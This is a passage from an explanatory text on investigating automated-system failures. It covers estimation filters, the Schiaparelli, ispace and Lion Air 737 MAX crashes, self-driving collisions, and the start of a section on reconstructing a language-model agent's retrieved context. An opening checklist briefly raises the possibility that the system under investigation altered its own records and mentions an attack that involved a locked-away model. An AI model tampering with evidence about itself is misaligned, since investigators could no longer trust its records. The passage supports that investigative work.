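- The exact version of the software or model, its settings and the harness code, with a way to run them again. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.
- Evidence of the real state at that moment from a source that the system could not have altered.
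- A common timeline, with an estimate of the error wherever the order of two events matters.
- A list of the checks that were open to the system at the time, with the tools, permissions and time it had for them.
- An estimate of how much is missing, from an independent list such as a victim's log, and a description of any search that selected the records.
- The history of the records themselves: who chose them, who removed parts of them, and who could have changed them, including the system under investigation.

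## Tracing false readings through sensors and state estimation

An investigator who has the raw sensor data and the exact software version can look for the point where a wrong value entered the system. In a spacecraft or an aircraft, the search usually centres on the state estimate, since the control software acts on it. The estimate can be wrong even when the sensors work. A European Mars lander and a Japanese Moon lander both crashed with altimeters that were working properly.

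### How readings become an estimate

A lander's computer estimates altitude in a repeating loop. It predicts the current altitude from the last estimate and the craft's motion, compares the prediction with the new reading, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference. The latest reading alone isn't enough because readings are noisy, some never arrive, and a radar beam measures distance along the beam, which equals the altitude only if the beam points straight down. The standard form of this loop is the *Kalman filter*, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman described in 1960. Self-driving cars use variants of it to track the vehicles around them.

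Alongside each value, the filter keeps a *variance*, the average squared error to expect if its assumptions are right. Suppose it predicts an altitude $\hat x^-$ with variance $P^-$, and the altimeter then gives a reading $z$ whose error has variance $R$. The surprise $\nu$ (engineers call it the *innovation*) and its variance $S$ are

$$\nu = z - \hat x^-, \qquad S = P^- + R$$

The filter corrects its prediction by a fraction $K$ of the surprise, called the *gain*:

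$$K = \frac{P^-}{S}, \qquad \hat x = \hat x^- + K\nu, \qquad P = (1-K)\,P^-$$

The gain is near 1 when the prediction is uncertain, so the estimate follows the reading, and near 0 when the sensor is noisy. Before the next reading, the filter moves the estimate forward by the expected motion and adds a fixed amount $Q$ to the variance. This *process noise* allows for gusts, engine variations and anything else the motion model leaves out.

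Sensors sometimes produce nonsense, so designers usually have the filter test each reading against its prediction. The filter computes $\nu^2/S$, where $\nu$ is the difference between the reading and the prediction, and $S$ is the expected variance of that difference. If the result is above 6.63, the filter discards the reading and keeps its prediction. A healthy sensor exceeds this limit only about once in a hundred readings, provided the assumed variances are right and the errors follow a bell curve.

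Suppose a filter predicts an altitude of 100 m with variance 4, and the altimeter reads 90 m with variance 1. The difference is −10 m, with variance 5, so the squared difference divided by its variance is 100/5 = 20. A healthy sensor would produce a ratio that large about once in 130,000 readings. The filter therefore rejects the reading and stays at 100 m, whereas accepting it would have moved the estimate to 92 m. But the ratio would also be 20 if the altimeter were right and the prediction wrong, because the test measures only how much the two disagree.

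What happens next depends on the design. Suppose the craft is hovering, the altimeter keeps reading 90 m, and the filter adds process noise of 3.2 at every step.

| Step | Variance of prediction | Variance of surprise | Squared surprise over its variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | Rejected |
| 2 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 12.2 | Rejected |
| 3 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 8.8 | Rejected |
| 4 | 13.6 | 14.6 | 6.8 | Rejected |
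| 5 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 5.6 | Accepted |

While the test rejects every reading, the prediction grows less certain, until the test accepts the altimeter's readings again and the estimate drops to 90.6 m. This corrects the estimate if the craft really is at 90 m, but if the altimeter has jammed, the same mechanism accepts a false value after a short delay.

### A drift that passes every test

A sensor whose error grows slowly can pass the test from the start. Suppose the craft hovers at exactly 100 m, the variances are the same as before, and there is no random noise, but the altimeter's error grows by 0.2 m at every step. The gain stays at 0.8 because each correction cuts the variance from 4 to 0.8 and the filter's process noise of 3.2 brings it back to 4.

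The surprise is 0.2 m at the first step, 0.24 m at the second and 0.248 m at the third, then settles at 0.25 m. The correction is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 m per step, which equals the drift, so the estimate stays a constant distance behind the false readings. The test ratio is 0.25²/5 = 0.0125, about 1/530 of the limit. After 50 steps, the altimeter is wrong by 10 m and the estimate by 9.95 m, but the typical error calculated from the filter's variance is still 0.9 m.

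With normal random noise added back, averaging the surprises would reveal the drift only slowly. An average surprise of 0.25 m would reach the 99 percent limit after about 530 steps, when the estimate would be more than 100 m out. Without noise, the altimeter could drift much faster, by up to 4.6 m per step, before the test rejected a reading.

The filter predicts each altimeter reading from earlier readings of the same altimeter. If the log shows only small differences between predicted and actual readings, an investigator can conclude that the readings changed gradually, but learns little about whether they were correct.

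### Schiaparelli: a good radar range and a false attitude

The European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli reached Mars on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) is a shortened version of the report by the agency's inquiry board. The lander carried a radar to measure its distance from the ground and an inertial measurement unit, which contains gyroscopes and accelerometers. The software calculated the lander's *attitude*, or which way it was pointing, by adding up the rotation rates from the gyroscopes. A false rate leaves an error in the calculated attitude that remains after the rate returns to normal.

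The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung beneath it about 2.5 times per second. One rotation rate exceeded the largest value the unit could measure, and the unit raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software added rotation to its attitude estimate at that maximum rate in one direction, although the lander was swinging back and forth. According to an ESA statement that Lakdawalla (2016) quotes, this lasted about one second. It left the estimate wrong by about 165 degrees, which would mean the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

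These figures imply a rate of very roughly 165 degrees per second. The engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, which at that rate would have caused an error of about 2.5 degrees. With an error that small, Tolker-Nielsen writes, the landing would probably have succeeded. Nobody had recorded the real duration when accepting the unit from its supplier or tested the unit at its limit after delivery.

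The swinging soon died down to less than 3 degrees, and for the next minute the false attitude had no visible effect. The heat shield came off on a timer. Then the radar switched on and gave correct distances, which the software had to convert to altitude. If the beam makes an angle $\theta$ with the downward vertical and the measured distance is $r$, then the altitude is

$$h = r\cos\theta$$

When the lander hangs upright, $\theta$ is close to 0 and the altitude $h$ is close to the measured distance $r$. The software combined a correct distance of 3.7 km with a false angle of 165 degrees, whose cosine is −0.966, and calculated an altitude of −3.57 km, which is below ground.

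The software did detect the problem. It compared changes in speed and altitude from the radar with those from the inertial unit, and this check failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had planned only for a faulty radar. Because the lander could not land without one, they programmed the software to start using the radar anyway after a time limit. The software never checked whether the attitude estimate was wrong.

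Within seconds, the lander released its parachute and rear shell because its estimated altitude was below the release height. The thrusters were set to switch off when the lander's energy, calculated from height and speed, fell below a threshold. On Mars, the estimated altitude of −3.57 km contributed about −13,000 joules per kilogram, while even a speed of 100 m/s would add only 5,000. The thrusters therefore fired for 3 seconds, whereas ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned time as 30 seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s.

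The computer had received enough correct information to expose the error but did not use it. A radar pointing at the sky would have received no echoes from the ground, so the echoes alone ruled out the estimated attitude. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several simple checks, including whether the altitude is negative and whether it has gone from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. The board also thought the lander could have used its radar to work out its attitude and might still have landed softly.

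The investigators used the accelerometers to check whether the gyroscope had failed or had measured a real motion. The inertial unit sat away from the lander's centre of gravity, so any rotation also produced acceleration at the unit. The rotation they calculated from the accelerometers agreed well with the gyroscope readings. Simulations by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which used a better parachute model than the European one, also produced many cases of swinging beyond the unit's limit. The violent motion was real, and the board concluded that the designers should have expected it.

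### The ispace lander: a correct reading rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. The published explanation comes from the company's own analysis of the flight data, not an outside inquiry. According to ispace (2023), the lander completed its planned braking and was descending upright at less than 1 m/s. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

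On the way to the landing site, the lander had crossed a cliff about 3 km high on the rim of a crater, which the newsletter Moon Monday identifies as Atlas. The lander's laser rangefinder correctly showed a sudden increase in the distance to the ground. The reading differed from the software's estimate by more than the allowed limit, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored its altitude readings from then on.

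The lander was flying normally when it passed over the cliff. Its model correctly predicted a smooth flight but did not account for the drop in the ground below. ispace had changed the landing site after the main design review in early 2021, and its simulations did not adequately reproduce the terrain along the route. If the terrain model had included the cliff, the software could have predicted the jump in measured altitude and accepted the reading.

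With a 3 km disagreement, the simple filter above would keep rejecting readings for about 424,000 steps, or nearly 12 hours at ten steps per second, so waiting for the prediction to become less certain would not have saved this lander. ispace has not published its filter's settings, so this figure only indicates the scale. The cliff accounts for only about 3 km of the 5 km error. An estimate could well pick up more error without an altimeter to correct it, but the company's announcement does not explain the rest.

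When the altimeter reading failed a comparison with the software's estimate, Schiaparelli's software used the radar anyway, while ispace's software stopped using the rangefinder. In both cases the altimeter was right and the estimate was wrong. Always trusting the altimeter, or always trusting the estimate, would therefore have prevented at most one of the crashes. The Schiaparelli board recommended using further evidence, such as the time since the descent began or the sign of the altitude, to decide which value to doubt.

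### The 737 MAX: one vane and two matching errors

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle at which the air meets its wings. If the angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The Boeing 737 MAX measures this angle with a vane on each side of the nose. Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the measured angle was high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On each flight, MCAS used only one of the two vanes.

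On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left-hand angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees higher than the right-hand one. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the automatic flight-control function MCAS was using the left-hand sensor. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. Each time the pilots used their electric trim switches to raise it, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. The flight recorder shows at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people, after MCAS again acted on false readings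 from one sensor.

A repair workshop in Florida had overhauled the Lion Air sensor, and an engineer fitted it the day before the accident. Inside each sensor, two *resolvers* measure the vane's rotation separately and send their readings to different computers, to protect against the failure of one resolver. In December 2018, investigators visited the workshop and showed how both resolvers could be wrong at once. A technician's angle meter had a "relative" mode, which subtracted a stored offset from every reading it displayed. With the meter in this mode, the investigators calibrated a sensor so that both resolvers were wrong by 25 degrees. The sensor then passed every test for return to service, because the tests used the same meter in the same mode.

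KNKT concludes that such a calibration error was the most likely origin of the 21 degrees. A different check, the installation test in the maintenance manual, could have exposed it. Boeing and American investigators ran that test on an aircraft fitted with a deliberately misaligned sensor. With the vane at its zero mark, the computer displayed −31.9 degrees, although the manual allows no more than 5 degrees either way. The engineer who fitted the sensor to the Lion Air aircraft did not record his test values, so KNKT could not determine what his test had shown.

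#### What a second sensor can and cannot catch

Comparing the two vanes' readings would also have revealed the error. Boeing's specification included a warning that appears when the readings differ by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds, but because of a software mistake, it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Lion Air was not among the roughly 20 percent of airlines that had chosen that display. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

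Comparing two sensors can show that something is wrong but not which sensor is wrong. The comparison would still have been useful here, because MCAS could have stopped acting while the pilots flew the aircraft. Schiaparelli could not do the same, because it needed an altitude estimate to land. A third sensor allows a majority vote, provided that no more than one sensor is wrong. KNKT notes that Boeing's safety analysis had rated an unintended MCAS activation as less serious than it proved to be, and under that rating the rules did not require a second sensor.

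The calculated benefit of a second sensor depends heavily on the assumption that the two fail independently. If each fails on one flight in 100,000, independent failures would coincide on one flight in 10 billion. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that affects both, such as the same badly calibrated test equipment, both fail together about once in 2 million flights, which is 5,000 times as often.

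The drifting altimeter example shows the same thing step by step. If a second, equally accurate altimeter does not drift, the difference between the two readings has a variance of 2, which puts the 99 percent limit at about 3.6 m. The drift reaches this limit at step 19, when the estimate is still less than 4 m wrong. If heat in a shared compartment makes both altimeters drift equally, the difference still averages zero and the second altimeter gives false reassurance.

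Investigators need to trace each apparently independent confirmation back to its origin. Lion Air's first officer asked the air traffic controller what altitude the radar display showed, and the controller replied 900 feet. The display showed the altitude the aircraft was transmitting, so the answer was not an independent measurement. A single fault can also trigger several warnings that look like separate faults. The pilots had warnings about disagreeing airspeeds, disagreeing altitudes and the pressure system behind the feel of the controls, and KNKT attributes all three to the misaligned sensor.

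### Rerunning the logged readings

An investigator can find where an estimate first went wrong by feeding the logged raw readings back through the same software. The rerun needs the original settings, the starting estimate and the readings in the order the software received them. Before drawing any conclusion about the cause, the investigator should check that the rerun's output matches the estimates the system stored or transmitted during the event. If it doesn't, something is missing or the software version is wrong.

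The investigator then needs a reference, the best available reconstruction of the real state. It can use evidence that the system never had, such as photographs of the crash site, and later readings that were not yet available at the moment in question. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (2018) did this kind of work for Schiaparelli, rebuilding its descent from the inertial and radar data with an explicit model of the radar's errors. If the rerun's estimate at step $k$ is $\hat x_k$ with variance $P_k$, and the reference is $x^{\text{ref}}_k$ with variance $P^{\text{ref}}_k$, then the two clearly disagree when

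$$\left|\hat x_k - x^{\text{ref}}_k\right| > 2.58\sqrt{P_k + P^{\text{ref}}_k}$$

This is the same test the filter runs, but with a better reference in place of the filter's prediction. It assumes that the errors of the estimate and the reference are independent, so a reference built mainly from the suspect sensor is useless here.

The first step to fail this test may come well after the fault began. In the drift example, with a reference variance of 0.1, the limit is about 2.4 m and the estimate crosses it at step 13, although nothing special happened at that step. The investigator has to trace the error back to where it started growing and examine what the software did there.

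| What the rerun shows where the error begins | Where to look next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The software accepted a false reading | The sensor, its calibration and its installation | The drifting altimeter |
| The software rejected a correct reading | The prediction, the terrain model and the rejection limit | ispace's rangefinder |
| A correct reading became false when the software converted it | The other values used in the conversion | Schiaparelli's radar distance |
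| The software substituted a value for a missing or saturated reading | The rule for substitution and how long it applied | Schiaparelli's rotation rate |

Schiaparelli appears twice because its estimates of altitude and attitude went wrong at different times. A rerun that tracked only altitude would show the first error after the radar came on, which might suggest a radar fault. Tracking attitude as well would show that the trouble began when the parachute opened, nearly a minute before the radar switched on. RocketSTEM's *Why did Schiaparelli crash during landing?* (2017) reports that within weeks of the crash, ESA's engineers reproduced the false altitude and its consequences in simulations of the control system.

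Reruns can also rule out a suspected cause. Specialists who examined Schiaparelli's software found a sign error in its handling of saturated rotation rates. Tests after the flight showed that this error had no influence on the failure, although it could have seemed to explain the lander's negative altitude estimate. An attitude error in the opposite direction would have been just as damaging, and its size depended on how long the saturation flag stayed set.

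A correction to the logged data is valid only up to the point where a better estimate would have changed what the vehicle did. After that, the sensors would have recorded different readings. Schiaparelli reached this point late because it hung passively from its parachute until the rear shell separated, so an investigator can correct the attitude and keep using the real readings up to then. After the separation, only a simulator can show how the landing would have gone, and its assumptions need as much scrutiny as the flight software's. The project's pre-flight simulator had too gentle a parachute, and its model of the inertial unit came from the main contractor without validation by the supplier. If the simulated unit had used a 15-millisecond flag, the simulated lander would probably have landed safely, which would have hidden the cause of the crash.

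On Lion Air 610, the 21-degree difference between the two vanes was present from the take-off run, so rerunning the flight would not show when the error began. The recorder also held data from 18 earlier flights, and the difference first appeared on the flight immediately before the accident, just after the engineer had replaced the left-hand sensor. The disagreement alone could not show which vane was wrong, but this history identified the left one and led the investigators back to the workshop.

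## Tracing what a self-driving car perceived before a crash

A lander's software mainly has to estimate the lander's own position and motion. A self-driving car's software also has to identify what else is on the road and predict what those things will do next. Its belief about a pedestrian therefore includes whether something is there, what it is, how it is moving and where it will be in three seconds. Any of these can be wrong while the others are right, so an investigator has to check each one.

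### From sensor readings to a planned path

Driving software often computes these parts in stages, and each stage can discard information that a later one needs.

*Detection* groups raw sensor readings into objects with a position and a size. The readings come from cameras, radar and, on many cars, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. To keep the car from braking for blowing leaves, the software usually drops very faint or small groups of readings. If it drops the readings from a pedestrian, she never appears in the list of objects.

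*Classification* gives each object a label such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. The software may calculate a 40 percent probability that an object is a bicycle, 35 percent that it is a pedestrian and 25 percent that it is something else. If it passes on only the label "bicycle", the later stages receive no information about how close the probabilities were.

*Tracking* links detections of the same object over time to determine its speed and direction. If the software fails to link them, it treats the object as new and loses its history. *Prediction* then estimates where the object may go, based on its motion and on what such objects usually do, but tends to leave out unusual paths. Finally, *planning* chooses the car's own path and speed. A planning rule can make the car ignore a hazard even when every earlier stage was correct about it.

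The order of processing steps varies between systems. Some newer systems use a single neural network to turn camera images into a planned path, which leaves investigators with fewer intermediate values to read.

"The car failed to recognise the pedestrian" can mean three things. The car may not have sensed her, in which case the recorded list of objects has nothing at her position. It may have sensed but misclassified her, in which case the list has an object in the right place with the wrong label and often, as a result, the wrong predicted path. Or it may have classified her correctly but not acted on it, which is a planning fault.

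### The Tempe crash, second by second

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 produced an unusually detailed public record of these stages. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise.

Uber gave its logs and a playback of the sensor data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with speeds converted to km/h.

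| Seconds before impact | Assigned class | Predicted path | Speed | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path | 71 | Continues |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's path | 72 | Continues |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path | 72 | Continues |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car | 72 | Continues |
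| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | 72 | Continues |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path | 72 | Continues |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 72 | Continues |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's lane | 70 | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path | 70 | Registers an emergency and withholds braking |
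| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path | 65 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | 63 | Operator takes the wheel |

According to the log, the car's radar detected the woman more than three seconds before she became visible in the forward camera recordings. She became visible only about two seconds before impact, so someone who watched the video alone might wrongly conclude that the car had not sensed her in time.

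The speed column can also mislead. The car slowed by 9 km/h before the impact. The NTSB attributes the start of this deceleration to a right turn the car was due to make at the next junction, although it looks like late braking for the woman. The log does not show whether the slowdown planned at 0.2 seconds began before the operator took over.

#### How the software lost her direction of travel

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a *goal*, meaning what an object of that class would normally do. It generally assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored all the object's earlier positions when predicting its path.

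A single position contains no direction of travel, and two positions close together in time give only a rough one. If each measured position has a typical error $\sigma$, and the errors are independent, then the speed calculated from two positions $\Delta t$ apart has a typical error of

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t}$$

If the position error is 10 cm, the calculated speed is uncertain by 1.4 m/s after 0.1 seconds, about walking speed, but by only 0.05 m/s after three seconds. By 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car's sensors had been detecting the woman for three seconds, long enough to measure her sideways motion well. The software then classified her as a bicycle and began tracking her again without using her earlier positions.

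The software first lost its estimate of the woman's speed even earlier. The radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before the crash, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine.

The discarded history is only part of the explanation. The software classified the woman as a bicycle continuously from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. At normal walking speed, she would have moved about 1.5 m sideways in that time. The software had up to a second of unbroken history, but it kept predicting that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. The goal seems to have outweighed the observed motion, although the NTSB warns that the prediction depended on more factors than its table lists.

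According to the NTSB report, the software could predict from a person's observed speed that they would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as one. The NTSB also says that the design did not consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which slightly overstates the software's limits.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a revised version and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. However, that version also included other changes.

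#### A correct prediction without emergency braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software correctly predicted that the woman would be in the car's path. It still classified her as a bicycle, but that error no longer mattered, because a car should brake for a pedestrian or a bicycle. From then on, the car's failure to brake was a planning problem.

Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard, and did not alert the operator during that time. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking still could not prevent a crash after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften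 the impact. The design relied on the operator to intervene, but she had spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards where she kept her phone.

By a rough calculation, a car at 72 km/h needs about 42 m to stop within Uber's braking limits. The car was about 47 m away 2.5 seconds before the impact, so with a correct prediction at that point it could have stopped within those limits. At 1.2 seconds, about 21 m remained. The Tempe police determined that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 m if the brakes acted at once. Full braking at 1.2 seconds might just have avoided the collision, and would at least have made the impact much slower.

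The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than either fault. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. She survived with serious injuries.

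Cruise commissioned the public technical account from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), a study of the collision and its aftermath, describes the account as a redacted 86-page document. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, says it is heavily redacted and notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Outsiders therefore cannot check all of the analysis against the car's logs.

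Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman. Reuters' summary of Exponent's findings, *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024), lists a failure to detect her location among the car's errors. The two accounts are consistent if Axios is describing the time before the impact and Reuters the time after it. The car was tracking the woman when the other vehicle hit her, and it slowed marginally a fraction of a second before hitting her itself. She then fell, and most of her body except her legs dropped out of the lidar's view, as Carrier Management (2024) reports.

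The taxi's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. By then the software had three things wrong. It had classified the impact as a side collision, although the front of the car had hit her. It had not located her, although she was under the car. It had also failed to identify that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

The software tried to pull over to the kerb, which made sense given those beliefs. If another vehicle has clipped the side of a car and nobody is in the way, moving out of traffic is usually safer than staying put. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car dragged the pedestrian about 6 m at 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Exponent concluded that misclassifying the collision led the car to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop where it was.

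The car had information that pointed to what had actually happened. It had tracked a person who was flung directly into its path, detected an impact, and then lost track of her. Since a person can't vanish, losing track of her was a reason to stay still, much as Schiaparelli's negative altitude was a reason to doubt its attitude estimate.

An account of this collision also has to continue past the moment the car first hit the woman, or it would leave out the misclassified collision and everything that followed from it. Cruise says in its statement on the findings that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits partly because the department believed the company had not disclosed the pull-over manoeuvre at a meeting the morning after.

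### Impaired cameras and blocked views

A self-driving car's software can list no objects because the road is clear or because low sun has blinded the cameras. Suppose a stationary vehicle is ahead 2 percent of the time, and the cameras miss 0.1 percent of such vehicles in clear conditions and 60 percent in glare. If the cameras detect nothing, the chance that a vehicle is there is about 1 in 49,000 in clear conditions and 1 in 83 in glare. The reliability of an empty list therefore depends on the state of the sensors, which the software also has to estimate.

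The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating this question in Tesla's cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it introduced software meant to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, which covers an estimated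 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

The alleged defect combines a failure to detect poor visibility with a failure to warn about it, and the two failures need different repairs. Suppose a car drives into thick dust eight seconds before a crash, and the software alerts the driver only one second before impact. If the software detected the poor visibility within a second but delayed the alert, it needs a better rule for alerts. If it took seven seconds to detect the poor visibility and then alerted the driver at once, it needs a better detector.

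NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for the data needed to distinguish these cases. Tesla has to state how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view and then to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert could leave the driver unaware of the problem even when the software has detected it.

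Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of such crashes. Tesla's reply to the letter was due on 12 August 2026. The investigation is open, and NHTSA has not established a defect.

Working sensors can also miss a person because something blocks their view. On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, hit a child who had run out between vehicles near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's account that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her.

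If Waymo's account is correct, the car detected the child as soon as it could. It is still unclear whether the car should have been going more slowly past a line of vehicles, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, including their speed, and the NTSB is investigating separately.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

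Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Since 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin have repeatedly driven past such buses. In one case in Austin, a student was still in the road, according to a school district letter described in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Nobody has reported an injury. There are three quite different explanations for the incidents.

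The first explanation is that the car did not sense the school bus's signals. After a video from Atlanta led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025, Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the angle of its car's approach. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes this statement alongside NHTSA's summary, in which the car stopped beside the bus and then drove around its front. The two accounts are compatible, because a car might stop for a large obstacle without detecting the lights. Images from the car's cameras could show whether Waymo's claim is correct.

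In its December 2025 recall filing, Waymo gave a different explanation for such incidents in general. The software contained a rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to the filing, as quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car that was already yielding to a school bus could conclude that it might be in the way and drive on to clear the path. In such cases, the car classified the bus correctly and mainly failed to act correctly on that classification. It may also have held a false belief, since a bus that has stopped to let children off does not need the car to move.

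RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo had updated all 2,895 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. In the best-documented incident, on 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The NTSB counted six vehicles, including the Waymo car, that passed the bus during the stop.

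The car had asked a remote agent for information that was available, and the agent's answer was false. The question suggests that the software's estimate of the signals was uncertain, but it does not prove this, because software can also send such questions routinely. An investigator would need the software's estimates from before and after the answer, and the images that the agent had. If the software had already detected the flashing lights and then let the agent's answer override that detection, better cameras would make no difference, and the repair would have to change how the software weighs a remote answer against its sensor data.

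The NTSB and NHTSA investigations are both open. CBS News reported in January, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that the NTSB investigation could take 12 to 14 months. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, which examines whether a recall has fixed the problem. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly around school buses and had received no citations since March.

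Multiple causes could explain why the incidents continued after the update, although NHTSA has not established this. Changing the rule about obstructing buses could stop cars from driving on after they had correctly yielded, but it would not help a car whose cameras could not pick up the lights or one that received a wrong answer from a remote agent. To test this explanation, NHTSA would have to examine the camera images, object list and remote assistance messages for each later incident.

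## Reconstructing what a language-model agent had retrieved and remembered

The model in a language-model agent receives only the text that its harness puts into the context. A company's documents pass through several stages before reaching that context. Each stage can leave something out, much as driving software can lose a pedestrian at any stage between the camera and the planned path, and each can also let in something false. To find out what the model had to work with, an investigator has to rebuild its exact input for the step at which it acted.

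### How a harness assembles the context

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer refund requests, and a customer asks whether she can still return a pair of shoes. The harness, or the model itself, turns her message into a search query such as "refund period shoes". A search program compares the query with an *index*, a searchable copy of the shop's documents cut into short passages. Many indexes represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A second program may then rerank the results. The harness keeps the best few, shortens them to fit a length limit and drops the rest. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*.

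The retrieved passages are only part of the input. As Ezell and colleagues describe, the harness may use a template to combine them with the developer's system prompt, the user's request and the output of tools. Some harnesses also add memory, which is notes the agent saved in earlier sessions. On long tasks, compaction replaces the older part of the input with a summary.

| Step | What can go wrong | What to save |
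|---|---|---|
| Query | The query omits the word that matters | The exact query and the message behind it |
| Search | The index lacks the document or holds an old copy | The text of every passage returned, with its document version and score |
| Ranking | The right passage ends up too far down the list | The whole ranked list, including the passages the harness dropped |
| Truncation | The cut removes an exception at the end of a passage | The length limits and the text before and after the cut |
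| Tool results | The harness shortens the output or hides an error | The raw output, any error code and the text passed to the model |
| Memory | An old note no longer applies | The note, its date and the session that produced it |
| Compaction | The summary omits an instruction | The context before and after, and the summary |
| Final assembly | The harness leaves out a part or puts it in the wrong place | The complete text sent to the model, in order |

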